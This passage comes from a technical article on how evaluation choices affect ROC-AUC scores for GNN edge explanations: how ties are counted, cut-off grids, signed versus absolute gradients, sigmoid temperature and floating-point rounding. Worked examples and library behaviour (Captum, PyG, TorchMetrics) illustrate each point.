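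ROC-AUC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

In the seven-edge example, a binary mask of all edges scoring at least 0.65 contains one of the three ground-truth edges and one of the four background edges, so its ROC-AUC is (1/3 + 1 − 1/4)/2, or 0.542. The magnitude threshold at 0.65 gave 0.583 because it ranked the ground-truth edge at 0.9 above the background edge at 0.7, whereas the mask gives both edges the same score.

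Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same formula and objects to how people use it. A binary predictor has only one achievable combination of true and false positive rates. The usual calculation connects that point to the corners of the plot with straight lines, which suggests operating points that the predictor does not offer. In one example, a predictor correctly classifies 50 of 85 positives and 52 of 84 negatives. Its ROC-AUC is 0.604 if ties get half credit and 0.364 if they get none. Most of the statistical packages Muschelli tried gave 0.604, but one of two Stata commands gave 0.364. Muschelli recommends that researchers state how they treat ties.

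An explainer that gives every edge the same score gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 because ties earn half credit. It would get 0 if ties earned nothing and 1 if they counted as wins. A custom scoring script that checks whether a ground-truth edge's score is greater than or equal to a background edge's score counts ties as wins, so a high threshold would appear to produce a perfect explanation.

When background edges greatly outnumber ground-truth edges, the formula also favours large masks. Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring edges in GNNExplainer's masks on BA-Shapes. For the top nodes of houses, the best six edges contained on average 65% of the ground-truth edges, and the best 20 contained 98%. If there are 739 candidate edges, six of them in the house, a binary mask of the best six would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.82 and a mask of the best 20 about 0.98, even though both come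 from the same ranking. The larger mask includes about 14 background edges, but these raise the false positive rate by less than two percentage points.

Himmelhuber and colleagues point out that the usual choice of a six-edge mask leaks information about the correct answer into the explanation, because evaluators choose that size knowing that a house has six edges. Small masks may also fail to preserve the prediction they are meant to explain. When Himmelhuber and colleagues fed the six-edge masks back into the network, the predicted class changed for 66% of top nodes, a change that ROC-AUC does not detect.

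### Fixed grids of cut-offs

Ties can also arise inside the ROC-AUC calculation, after the evaluator has processed the scores. An exact calculation places a cut-off at every distinct score, so two edges tie only if their scores are equal. The scikit-learn code by Gramfort, Blondel and colleagues does this by sorting the scores and adding a point to the curve wherever the value changes.

Other functions save memory by using a fixed grid of cut-offs. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.metrics.AUC* and PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.binary_binned_auroc* both use 200 by default, spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The Lightning AI metric is exact by default but offers a grid as an option. With a grid, two scores between the same neighbouring cut-offs count as tied. The grid is therefore a weakly increasing transformation, so the bounds A/2 and (1 + A)/2 also apply to it.

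PyTorch gives an example with positive cases scored 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 and one negative case scored 0.5. Two of the three positives score higher than the negative, so the exact ROC-AUC is 0.667. With cut-offs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the scores 0.5 and 0.7 fall into the same interval and count as a tie, so the function returns 0.5. TensorFlow gives an example with three cut-offs, where the positives score 0.3 and 0.9 and the negatives score 0 and 0.5. The cut-offs merge all but the highest score, which turns one correctly ordered pair and one incorrectly ordered pair into ties. The two errors happen to cancel, so the result is still the exact value, 0.75.

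Two hundred cut-offs are about 0.005 apart, and edge gradients are often smaller than that. If two ground-truth edges have absolute gradients of 0.004 and 0.003 and two background edges have 0.002 and 0.001, the exact score is 1. On the grid, all four edges fall between 0 and 0.005, so they tie and the score is 0.5. The grid acts as an unintended magnitude threshold of about 0.005. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the quality of the approximation "may vary dramatically" with the number of cut-offs and may be poor unless the scores are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

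Negative scores cause a further problem in the torcheval function. The PyTorch source code counts an edge only at cut-offs that its score reaches, and the lowest cut-off is 0. The calculation therefore excludes edges with negative gradients, even from the total number of pairs. An evaluator who passed in signed gradients would get a ROC-AUC for the non-negative edges only, without an error message.

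Applying a sigmoid first brings negative scores into range, but it also makes the temperature matter. Sigmoid outputs of absolute gradients lie between 0.5 and 1, so they use only half of the grid. The first cut-off above 0.5 is about 0.5025, which corresponds to an absolute gradient of about 0.01 × T. At T = 1, all absolute gradients below about 0.01 therefore tie with zero. This limit is ten times the threshold of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues used. At T = 0.01, only those below about 0.0001 tie with zero, but all those above about 0.053 tie with one another, because their outputs lie beyond the last cut-off below 1. The temperature can therefore change a grid-based score even in exact arithmetic, because it moves the edges relative to the cut-offs while preserving their order.

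The same applies if an evaluator uses a fixed threshold after the sigmoid instead of before it. Zeroing all outputs below 0.6 removes absolute gradients below about 0.41 at T = 1, but only those below about 0.041 at T = 0.1.

### A change of grid that reordered methods

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) compared results from a coarse grid and a much finer one in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They studied circuit localization, which treats the inside of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, as a graph of components and looks for the few edges responsible for a behaviour. They used small transformers whose correct circuits were known by construction, so they could score each method by the ROC-AUC of its edges, as on BA-Shapes.

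Their main evaluation used ten cut-offs, called sparsity levels, which keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The two largest levels are 50% and 100%, so the lower-ranked half of all edges forms a single tied group, and the next 30% form another. The smallest levels are too fine for many of the graphs. The median test graph has 262 edges, and 0.1% of that is less than one edge.

They then repeated the evaluation with a cut-off at every distinct score. The table gives the median ROC-AUC over 16 test cases. GCL, their own method, is a GNN trained on known circuits. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect from gradients, and ACDC tests removing edges one at a time.

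| Method | Ten sparsity levels | Every distinct score |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | below 0.946 | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | highest, above 0.950 | 0.975 |
| EAP | below 0.946 | 0.960 |
| GCL | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer, adapted to circuits | 0.950 | 0.887 |

PGExplainer and GCL ranked second and third with ten cut-offs, but fell behind ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP when every distinct score was used as a cut-off. The choice of cut-offs therefore determined whether EAP, a gradient-based method, ranked above or below both.

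Ties probably account for part of this, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. For GCL, Tan and colleagues reselected the configuration under the finer evaluation and got a different network. ACDC does not score every edge, so even its finer curve has at most 16 points plus the two ends. In the main evaluation, they also chose separately for each method between two procedures for turning scores into circuits, and between raw and absolute scores. PGExplainer's fall is consistent with its correct edges tending to rank low within the tied groups, where the coarse grid gave them half credit.

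Tan and colleagues treat the ten-level version as their primary result because it evaluates every method on circuits of the same ten sizes, which are also the sizes they use to measure how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. The choice of version also affects how much the graph structure appears to help. Removing the connections through which GCL passes messages lowered its median from 0.946 to 0.926 in the ten-level version and from 0.945 to 0.858 in the finer one.

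## What taking the absolute value does to the score

Taking the absolute value can reverse the order of two edges, so it can change the ROC-AUC from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A magnitude threshold has a more limited effect because it can only create ties.

### When two edges swap places

Take a ground-truth edge with gradient x and a background edge with gradient y. Ranked by signed value, the ground-truth edge wins if x − y is positive. Ranked by magnitude, it wins if |x| is larger than |y|, which is the same as x² − y² being positive. Since

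x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y)

the two rankings agree on the pair when x + y is positive and disagree when x + y is negative. If x and y are equal in size but opposite in sign, the pair becomes a tie.

Taking the absolute value keeps two positive gradients in the same order and reverses the order of two different negative gradients. A positive and a negative gradient swap if the negative one has the larger absolute value. Each swap changes the total by one point, and each new tie changes it by half a point. If every gradient at a node is negative, a ROC-AUC of A becomes 1 − A.

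A third convention is the positive part, which keeps positive gradients and replaces negative ones with zero. The table compares all three on small examples with two ground-truth and two background edges.

| Ground-truth gradients | Background gradients | Signed value | Positive part | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 | −3, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, −1 | −3, −1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

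In the first two rows, every pair has a negative sum, so taking the absolute value reverses the order of every pair. The positive part keeps the signed order in these rows because each pair contains one positive and one negative gradient. In the third row, the ground-truth edge at −1 ranks above both background edges by signed value, but the positive part sets all three to zero, so both comparisons become ties. The positive part is a weakly increasing transformation, so the limits for ties apply, and a signed score of 1 cannot fall below 0.5.

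The score also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after the sigmoid. Taking it before gives the magnitude score. If the sigmoid is applied first, it keeps the signed gradients in the same order and makes every value positive, so taking the absolute value afterwards changes nothing and the result is the signed score.

### What each convention measures

The three conventions differ in how they rank an edge that counts against the prediction relative to an edge that has no effect. The signed value ranks the opposing edge lower, the positive part ties the two, and the magnitude ranks the opposing edge higher.

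On a graph like BA-Shapes, taking the absolute value of a single edge's gradient can change the ROC-AUC considerably. Suppose a node has six house edges and 733 background edges, 600 of the background edges have a gradient of exactly zero, and one house edge has a gradient of −0.3. By signed value, that house edge ranks below all 600. By positive part, it ties with them. Each tie counts as half a pair, so this adds 300 out of 4,398 pairs, or 0.068, to the score. By magnitude, the house edge ranks above all 600, which adds 0.136 compared with signed value. Both increases assume that all other comparisons stay the same.

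The signed value and the positive part are both suitable for finding edges that support the prediction. The signed value also ranks the opposing edges from weakest to strongest. The absolute value is suitable for finding edges that affect the output in either direction.

The right convention depends on what the labels mean, as the red-and-blue task that He and colleagues used shows. In a simplified example, a node has three red, two blue and 20 grey neighbours, and the gradients for the prediction "red" are 1 for each red neighbour, −1 for each blue one and 0 for each grey one.

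| Edges labelled as ground truth | Signed value | Positive part | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 1 | 0.955 |
| Red and blue | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The gradients are correct in both rows. If the labels mark evidence for "red", magnitude loses points because the blue edges tie with the red ones. If the labels mark every edge the network uses, the signed value loses points because it ranks the blue edges below the grey ones.

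Motif benchmarks do not specify which kind of label they use. Luo and colleagues treat edges inside motifs as "positive" and all others as "negative", referring only to membership in the motif, not to the sign of any gradient. Someone who plants a house motif to determine a node's class presumably expects the house as a whole to support that class, which does not require each of its six edges to raise the logit.

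### The argument for magnitude

A network can use a motif edge whose gradient is negative. Suppose a network takes the weighted average of three messages with values 4, 3 and 2, all from edges of the house, and this average is the logit. With all weights at 1, the logit is 3. Differentiating the average gives

∂F / ∂w(e) = (message on e − average) / (sum of weights)

so the three edge gradients are 1/3, 0 and −1/3. The last edge carries a message of 2, which would raise the logit if the network simply added messages up. Here it pulls the average down. By signed value, it ranks below every background edge with no effect, although the network plainly reads its message. Magnitude moves it to the top, level with the first edge.

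Taking the absolute value does not help the middle edge. Its gradient is zero because its message equals the average, so it ties with irrelevant edges under all three conventions. An evaluator who holds the sum of the weights fixed when differentiating gets gradients of 4/3, 1 and 2/3. These are all positive, so the sign convention makes no difference to these edges.

An edge with a negative logit gradient can also support the prediction. For example, if there are only two classes, strengthening a house edge might lower the predicted class's logit at a rate of 0.2 and the other class's logit at a rate of 0.9. The edge then supports the prediction, because its log-odds gradient is 0.7. Taking the absolute value of the logit gradient corrects the sign but gives the edge a score of only 0.2 rather than 0.7.

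Taking the absolute value also keeps the score the same if the code reverses the gradient's sign, for example by differentiating the negative log-probability. With signed values, that mistake would turn a ROC-AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

### The argument against magnitude

In the first row of the four-edge table, both ground-truth edges count against the prediction, yet ranking edges by magnitude gives a perfect score. A reader who took the map as a list of reasons for the prediction would mistake evidence against it for evidence in its favor. In the second row, the ground-truth edges are the only ones that support the prediction, but ranking by magnitude gives a score of 0 because the two background edges oppose the prediction more strongly than the ground-truth edges support it.

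How often this happens depends on the network. In the two-colour task, He and colleagues trained a network with a single logit, so evidence for blue had to appear as evidence against red. When they added green as a third colour, edges from neighbours of other colours no longer had negative gradients for "red". They explain that a network with several classes can learn the positive evidence for each class separately. BA-Shapes has four classes, so opposing edges could be less common there than the two-colour task suggests. However, the averaging example above produces negative gradients with any number of classes.

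On balance, using absolute gradients is defensible for showing that an explainer finds the edges a network is sensitive to, but it is a poor way to show that the explainer finds the evidence for a prediction. Motif labels are compatible with both claims, so a high score with either signed or absolute gradients cannot show that the choice was right.

### Combining the two directions of an edge

The two arcs of an undirected edge carry different messages, so their gradients can differ in sign. An evaluator who wants one score per undirected edge has to combine the two gradients, and the result depends on whether they take the absolute value before or after adding.

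If the gradients are +2 and −2, adding first gives 0. Taking absolute values first gives 4. In general, for gradients a and b with opposite signs,

|a| + |b| − |a + b| = 2 × min(|a|, |b|)

and for gradients with the same sign the two procedures agree. The next table scores that edge as ground truth against one background edge whose two gradients are both +1.5.

| Procedure | Ground-truth score | Background score | ROC-AUC |
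|---|---|---|---|
| Rank each direction separately, by signed value | 2 and −2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank each direction separately, by magnitude | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| Add, then take the absolute value | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If a single weight w controls both directions of an edge, the chain rule makes the derivative of the output with respect to w equal to the sum of the two gradients. A sum of 0 means that slightly strengthening the whole edge leaves the output unchanged, because the two effects cancel. Taking absolute values before adding instead measures how sensitive the output is to the two messages when each can vary on its own. An evaluator who describes the result as the gradient of an undirected edge should therefore add the gradients before taking the absolute value.

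*Explaining GNN Model Predictions using Captum*, a tutorial that PyG (PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for GNNs) lists among its *Colab Notebooks and Video Tutorials*, explains which bonds in a molecule lead a network to classify it as mutagenic. The code gives every stored edge a weight of 1, differentiates the output with respect to these weights and takes absolute values. It then divides by the largest value and adds the scores for the two directions of each bond. The division does not affect the ranking within one molecule, but the addition can give an undirected edge a score as high as 2, outside the range from 0 to 1.

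### What attribution software returns by default

The tutorial gets its gradients from Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. Captum's function for plain gradients, Saliency, returns absolute values unless the user turns off its *abs* setting. The reasoning in Captum's *attribution algorithms* is that gradients are the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network, and that the absolute value of a coefficient can represent the importance of its feature.

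Users of PyG may never see the *abs* setting. PyG's Captum wrapper, CaptumExplainer, takes the name of an attribution method and passes on any other settings the user supplies, but doesn't set *abs* itself, as PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer* shows. A user who asks only for "Saliency" therefore gets magnitudes, and needs to add *abs=False* to get signed gradients.

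Other methods in Captum, the same library, keep the signs of their attributions. The Integrated Gradients example in *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's PyPI page, includes attributions of −0.5922 and −5.1991. CaptumExplainer offers both Saliency and Integrated Gradients, so changing "Saliency" to "IntegratedGradients" changes the sign convention as well as the method. If the ROC-AUC then changes, the cause may be the signs rather than the accumulation of gradients along a path.

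This effect could be large. Suppose Saliency and Integrated Gradients produced identical signed values for some node, with the motif edges at −3 and −2 and the background edges at 1 and 0.5. With default settings, Saliency would get a ROC-AUC of 1 and Integrated Gradients would get 0.

The tutorial avoids the mismatch by taking the absolute value of its Integrated Gradients results too. As a result, the values generally no longer add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual graph and its output on the baseline, where all edge weights are zero, as signed Integrated Gradients values do. The tutorial concludes that Integrated Gradients tends to give more accurate explanations than Saliency, but it bases this on drawings of a molecule and does not try either method with signed values.

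### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers who explain image classifiers have disagreed for years about how to treat negative gradients. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, sort earlier work into three groups. Researchers in the first group discard negative gradients because they believe these come from inactive neurons or belong to competing classes. Those in the second hold that the meaning of negative gradients depends on the dataset or even on the individual image. Those in the third treat them as informative about the target class, and one study in this group found that a gradient's size may be far more informative than its direction.

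Huang and Liu agree with the third group. Their method adds random noise to several copies of an image, computes the gradients for each copy and averages their absolute values. SmoothGrad, an older method, also averages over noisy copies but can keep the signs. As with the two directions of an edge, opposite gradients cancel if the signs are kept. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in one copy and −2 in another, the signed average is 0 and the average magnitude is 2.

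They recognise that absolute values can also amplify pixels unrelated to the target object. To counter this, they multiply each pixel's average magnitude by a factor based on how much its gradient varies between copies, which reduces the values of pixels with low variance. In tests on three image datasets, the full method outperformed seven other gradient-based methods on both their own measure and established ones.

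This result only modestly supports ranking edges by magnitude. The winning method combines absolute values with the variance factor, so its lead over other methods does not isolate the effect of the sign convention. The paper's measure also differs from ROC-AUC. It restores the highest-scoring parts of an image step by step and multiplies the network's confidence in the class by the share of the total score that those parts hold. That share depends on the actual values of the scores, so even a strictly increasing transformation of them could change the result.

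Magnitude probably also suits pixels better than edges. A dark object on a light background and a light object on a dark one can be equally good evidence for a class, but making a pixel brighter would raise the class score in one case and lower it in the other, so the sign reflects contrast more than support. Edge weights in an unweighted graph have no such symmetry, since every edge that is present has a weight of 1 and is naturally compared with its absence.

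### Reading a score far below 0.5

Methods that give unsigned explanations can also get a ROC-AUC below 0.5. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several explainers on BA-2motifs, a benchmark of 1,000 small graphs. Half contain a house and half contain a five-node cycle, and the network has to classify each graph by which one it contains. PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, got an average ROC-AUC of 0.133 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.045. GNNExplainer got 0.499, and GFlowExplainer, the method Li and colleagues proposed, got 0.854.

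A score of 0.133 means that a motif edge outranks a background edge in about 13% of comparisons, if there are no ties. For a graph with six house edges and 20 other edges, roughly the average size in this benchmark, that is 16 pairs out of 120. The average lies about eight standard deviations below 0.5, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain it. PGExplainer's scores are strongly related to the motif, but they usually rank motif edges below background edges.

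Reversing PGExplainer's ranking would raise its ROC-AUC from 0.133 to 1 − 0.133 = 0.867, slightly above GFlowExplainer's score. PGExplainer is still not the best method on the benchmark, because nobody could have known to reverse its ranking without looking at the ground-truth labels. A user who relied on its highest-scoring edges would have been looking mostly at the background. In this sense PGExplainer did worse than GNNExplainer, even though its scores contained more information about where the motif was.

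None of the processing steps for gradients would fix the result. PGExplainer's outputs already lie between 0 and 1, so taking absolute values changes nothing. A threshold could create ties, but it could not raise the score above about 0.57, the limit given by (1 + A)/2.

Li and colleagues do not explain the 0.133, which could have several causes. The network might recognise one motif and assign every other graph to the other class, in which case the second motif's edges might not matter much. PGExplainer might have learned to select the background edges. The benchmark's edge labels might not match the edges that the code scored. In a comparison on two other benchmarks, Li and colleagues found and corrected inconsistent ground-truth indexes in public code, but they do not connect this problem with BA-2motifs.

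In the same table, PGExplainer scores 0.974 on BA-Shapes and 0.843 on MUTAG, a set of real molecules, which makes it less likely that a mistake reversed its scores everywhere. Luo and colleagues had also reported that PGExplainer correctly identified the cycles in BA-2motifs, so the method does not always fail on this benchmark. Li and colleagues took their trained network from an earlier reproduction study. If all ten runs explained that network, the small spread between them shows only that the result is stable for that network, and another network might give a different result.

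A score this low for signed gradients needs two checks before it is interpreted. The first is whether the code differentiated a loss instead of a logit, and the second is what the score is when edges are ranked by gradient magnitude. A signed score near 0 with a magnitude score near 1 suggests that the motif edges have large negative gradients, as in the first four-edge example. If both scores are near 0, the motif edges mostly have smaller gradient magnitudes than the background edges too, and no sign convention will rank them at the top.

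Picking whichever direction scores higher biases the score upward. With six ground-truth edges and 20 background edges, the ROC-AUC of a random ranking, A, has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Taking the larger of A and 1 − A for each such graph would raise the average score of random rankings from 0.5 to about 0.61.

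## How sigmoid temperature changes the score through rounding

The sigmoid is the last processing step, after the absolute value and the threshold. Its temperature T cannot affect ROC-AUC in exact arithmetic, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores. But a computer can represent only some of the numbers between 0.5 and 1, and it rounds each output to one of them. Two different gradients can therefore round to the same output, which turns a win or a loss into a tie. The temperature determines which gradients become tied.

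### How a computer stores a gradient

PyTorch, the library PyG is built on, uses 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. As in scientific notation, but in binary, each number has a sign, 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits) and an exponent that sets its size. Because the number of digits is fixed, neighbouring numbers are very close together near zero and further apart as they grow.

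| Size of the number | Approximate gap to the next number |
|---|---|
| Near 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Near 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Raw gradients can therefore be tiny and still keep their order. About eight million 32-bit numbers lie between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a computer can easily distinguish those two gradients. The sigmoid maps them to values just above 0.5, where 32-bit numbers are much further apart. At T = 1 the exact outputs are 0.5000000025 and 0.5000000050, but the first 32-bit number above 0.5 is about 0.5000000596, so both outputs round to 0.5.

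No temperature avoids such ties altogether. The sigmoid maps the roughly 2.1 billion positive 32-bit floating-point numbers to values between 0.5 and 1, where there are only about 8.4 million such numbers. On average, about 255 possible inputs therefore map to each possible output. A tie affects ROC-AUC only when it is between a ground-truth edge and a background edge.

### The usable window of magnitudes

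Let x = |g|/T be the sigmoid's input. When x is small, the output is approximately 0.5 + x/4. This rounds to 0.5 unless x/4 is at least about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. So x must be roughly 10⁻⁷ or more for the output to exceed 0.5. The exact limit varies slightly between implementations because software rounds after each operation.

At the other end, the computer adds exp(−x) to 1 before dividing. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ larger, so the sum rounds to exactly 1 if exp(−x) is no more than half that gap, or 2⁻²⁴. The output is therefore exactly 1 for every x above about 16.6 (24 × ln 2), which is called saturation.

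Multiplying both limits by T gives the range of gradient magnitudes that the sigmoid can map to distinct values. In 32-bit arithmetic, this range runs from about 10⁻⁷ × T to 16.6 × T. In 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers have 53 significant binary digits, it runs from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × T to 36.7 × T.

| Temperature | 32-bit window | 64-bit window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.017 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 0.037 |
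| 1 | 10⁻⁷ to 16.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 36.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 to 16,600 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ to 36,700 |

Magnitudes below the window tie with zero, so a high temperature acts as a magnitude threshold. At T = 10,000, rounding alone removes gradients below about 0.001, the threshold that Wang and colleagues applied deliberately. Magnitudes above the window all tie at 1, so a low temperature acts as a ceiling.

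Even inside the window, two gradients that are too close together can round to the same sigmoid output. Near the lower end, inputs must differ by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee different outputs, so 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ tie at T = 1. The curve flattens towards the upper end, so the required difference grows to about 0.003 at x = 10 and 0.4 at x = 15.

Some networks run in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory and time, which makes the window much narrower. In the common half-precision format, which has 11 significant binary digits, the window runs from about 0.001 × T to 8 × T. An evaluator who applies the sigmoid in this format at T = 1 therefore unintentionally imposes what is in effect a threshold of about 0.001.

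### Ties at the bottom and ties at the top

Rounding never reverses an ordering, so the bounds for weakly increasing transformations apply, and a ROC-AUC of A can fall to A/2 at worst. How far it falls depends on whether the ties are at the top or bottom of the ranking, because background edges usually outnumber ground-truth edges and mostly have small gradients.

A node with six house edges and 733 background edges has 4,398 pairs of one house edge and one background edge. If its gradients rank all six house edges first, the ROC-AUC is 1. At a high temperature, three house edges and 700 background edges might round to 0.5, which turns 2,100 pairs into ties and lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.761. At a low temperature, all six house edges and 30 background edges might round to 1, which turns only 180 pairs into ties and lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.980.

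The second case is worse for anyone who wants to see the explanation. The six house edges are indistinguishable from 30 others, and picking six of those 36 edges at random would find one house edge on average. The ROC-AUC barely drops, because the house edges still rank above the remaining 703 background edges.

### Why negative inputs keep more detail

Saturation affects positive inputs at much smaller magnitudes than negative ones. The exact outputs for x = 20 and x = 21 are both within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, where 32-bit numbers are too far apart to distinguish them. The outputs for x = −20 and x = −21, about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, remain distinct because the gaps between 32-bit numbers are much smaller near zero. Different negative inputs continue to give distinct outputs down to about −88 in 32-bit arithmetic and −709 in 64-bit.

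For signed gradients, rounding can make the edges with the strongest support for a prediction tie while the edges with the strongest opposition keep their order. As a result, reversing all the signs may not turn a ROC-AUC of A into 1 − A, as it would without rounding. Suppose a ground-truth edge has a gradient of 30 and a background edge has a gradient of 20. At T = 1, both outputs are exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5. With the signs reversed, the inputs are −30 and −20, the outputs differ, and the ROC-AUC is 0 rather than 0.5.

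Absolute gradients are never negative, so the sigmoid maps them to values between 0.5 and 1, where floating-point numbers are spaced further apart than near 0. Applying the sigmoid to −|g|/T and ranking the smallest outputs first keeps the same order and removes the ceiling at 16.6 × T. Subtracting these outputs from 1 so that larger gradients score higher would bring the ceiling back, because the results would lie close to 1. Using −|g|/T also doesn't help with tiny gradients, which still map to around 0.5. Ranking |g| directly avoids both problems.

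### Seven edges at different temperatures

A small example shows the effects of both ends of the window. Three ground-truth edges have absolute gradients of 0.2, 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Four background edges have absolute gradients of 1 × 10⁻⁸, 8 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁹. Every ground-truth edge has a larger absolute gradient than every background edge, so the exact ROC-AUC is 1. The table gives the score after a 32-bit sigmoid, first without a threshold and then with a magnitude threshold of 0.001.

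| Temperature | What the sigmoid does without a threshold | ROC-AUC, no threshold | ROC-AUC, threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | All seven edges round to 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Six round to 1; the lowest background edge stays below | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Only the edge at 0.2 rounds to 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.001 | Only the edge at 0.2 rounds to 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 1 | The six small gradients round to 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
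| 10⁵ | The six small gradients round to 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10⁷ | All seven edges round to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At T = 10⁻⁶, the edge at 0.2 has x = 200,000, far above the window. This does not change the score, because no background edge saturates with it. The sigmoid easily separates the other six edges, whose x values lie between 0.001 and 0.02.

At T = 1, the ordinary sigmoid, the edge at 0.2 gets about 0.55 and ranks above all four background edges, which gives four points. The other two ground-truth edges tie with all four background edges, and these eight ties give another four points. The total is eight points out of 12, or 0.667. At T = 10⁷, the edge at 0.2 has an x of only 2 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds to the same value as the other edges.

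The gradients are the same in every row. If they rank the edges perfectly before rounding, rounding alone can therefore produce scores from 0.5 to 1.0, the range Wang and colleagues reported on BA-Shapes.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the score is 1 at T = 1 and still 1 at T = 10⁷. At T = 10⁻¹² it remains 0.5, because even the smallest gradient gives an x of 1,000. Higher precision moves the limits but doesn't remove them. The sigmoid itself must be computed in 64-bit, because converting its outputs afterwards cannot separate values that have already become equal.

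### A stable score with most of the order gone

With the threshold, the ROC-AUC stays at 0.667 as the temperature T rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁵. The score is stable only because the threshold has already set six of the seven gradients to zero. The sigmoid of zero is exactly 0.5 at every temperature, so those six edges always tie. The remaining gradient, 0.2, has an output above 0.5 until T reaches roughly two million, so its edge ranks above the others until then. An evaluator who varied T to check the result would probably find this stability reassuring, even though it comes from the threshold.

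If the explainer had ordered the six small gradients in the worst possible way, the two weaker ground-truth edges would have the smallest gradients. The exact ROC-AUC would then be 4/12, or 0.333, since only the ground-truth edge at 0.2 would rank above the edges outside the ground truth. The threshold would raise this to the same 0.667, and the result would be just as stable across temperatures.

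When one gradient is 0.2 and others are around 10⁻⁸, the order of the small ones can be real information or numerical noise, depending on how they were computed. A gradient that is small because the network multiplied small numbers together can be accurate to about seven digits, so its rank is meaningful. But if a small gradient is what remains after terms of around 0.2 cancel, the rounding errors in those terms are also about 10⁻⁸, and the order of such gradients means little.

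All of a node's gradients can also be small at once. The gradient of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, so when a two-class network gives its prediction a probability of 0.9999999, a logit gradient of 0.3 becomes a log-probability gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. At T = 1, the scores of all that node's edges could round to 0.5, which would give a per-node ROC-AUC of 0.5 even if the logit gradients ranked the house edges perfectly. An evaluator who wants to discard noise should set an explicit cut-off, because the one imposed by sigmoid rounding depends on T and the number format.

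### An automatic sigmoid in TorchMetrics

Evaluators who never apply a sigmoid themselves may still get these ties. If any score lies outside 0 to 1, the ROC-AUC metric in the TorchMetrics evaluation library treats the scores as logits and applies a sigmoid, always with T = 1.

In a bug report on TorchMetrics 1.4.3, *torchmetrics.functional.classification.binary_auroc gives wrong results when logits are large*, the GitHub user zbingsong (2024) passed in 15 scores between about 97.6 and 100, 14 of them for positive cases. Thirteen of the positives score above the only negative, so the ROC-AUC should be 13/14, or 0.9286, which scikit-learn returned. TorchMetrics returned 0.5. When zbingsong printed the scores after the sigmoid, all 15 were 1. zbingsong gives the limits above which the sigmoid rounds to 1 as 16.64 for 32-bit numbers and 36.74 for 64-bit ones, which are 24 × ln 2 and 53 × ln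 2.

Scores near 100 are unusual for edge gradients, so the lower end of the window may matter more here. A slight change to the seven-edge example is enough for the sigmoid to alter its ROC-AUC.

| Change to the seven gradients | Sigmoid applied | Exact ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC after the 32-bit sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 | not applicable |
| Top ground-truth edge: 0.2 becomes 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.667 |
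| Lowest background edge: 10⁻⁹ becomes −10⁻⁹ | Yes | 1 | 0.667 |

In the second row, the explainer gives more weight to a ground-truth edge that was already at the top, and the ROC-AUC score falls by a third. In the third row, the weight of a background edge changes by two billionths in the right direction, and the score again falls by a third.

To fix the saturation, zbingsong suggested dividing all scores by the largest magnitude before the sigmoid, which is the same as setting T to that magnitude. This would fix the example in the bug report, but it would not protect small scores from rounding. In the seven-edge example, dividing by 0.2 turns the weakest ground-truth gradient into 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, whose sigmoid still rounds to 0.5. Dividing separately for each batch would also cause a new problem, because scores from different batches would have different divisors.

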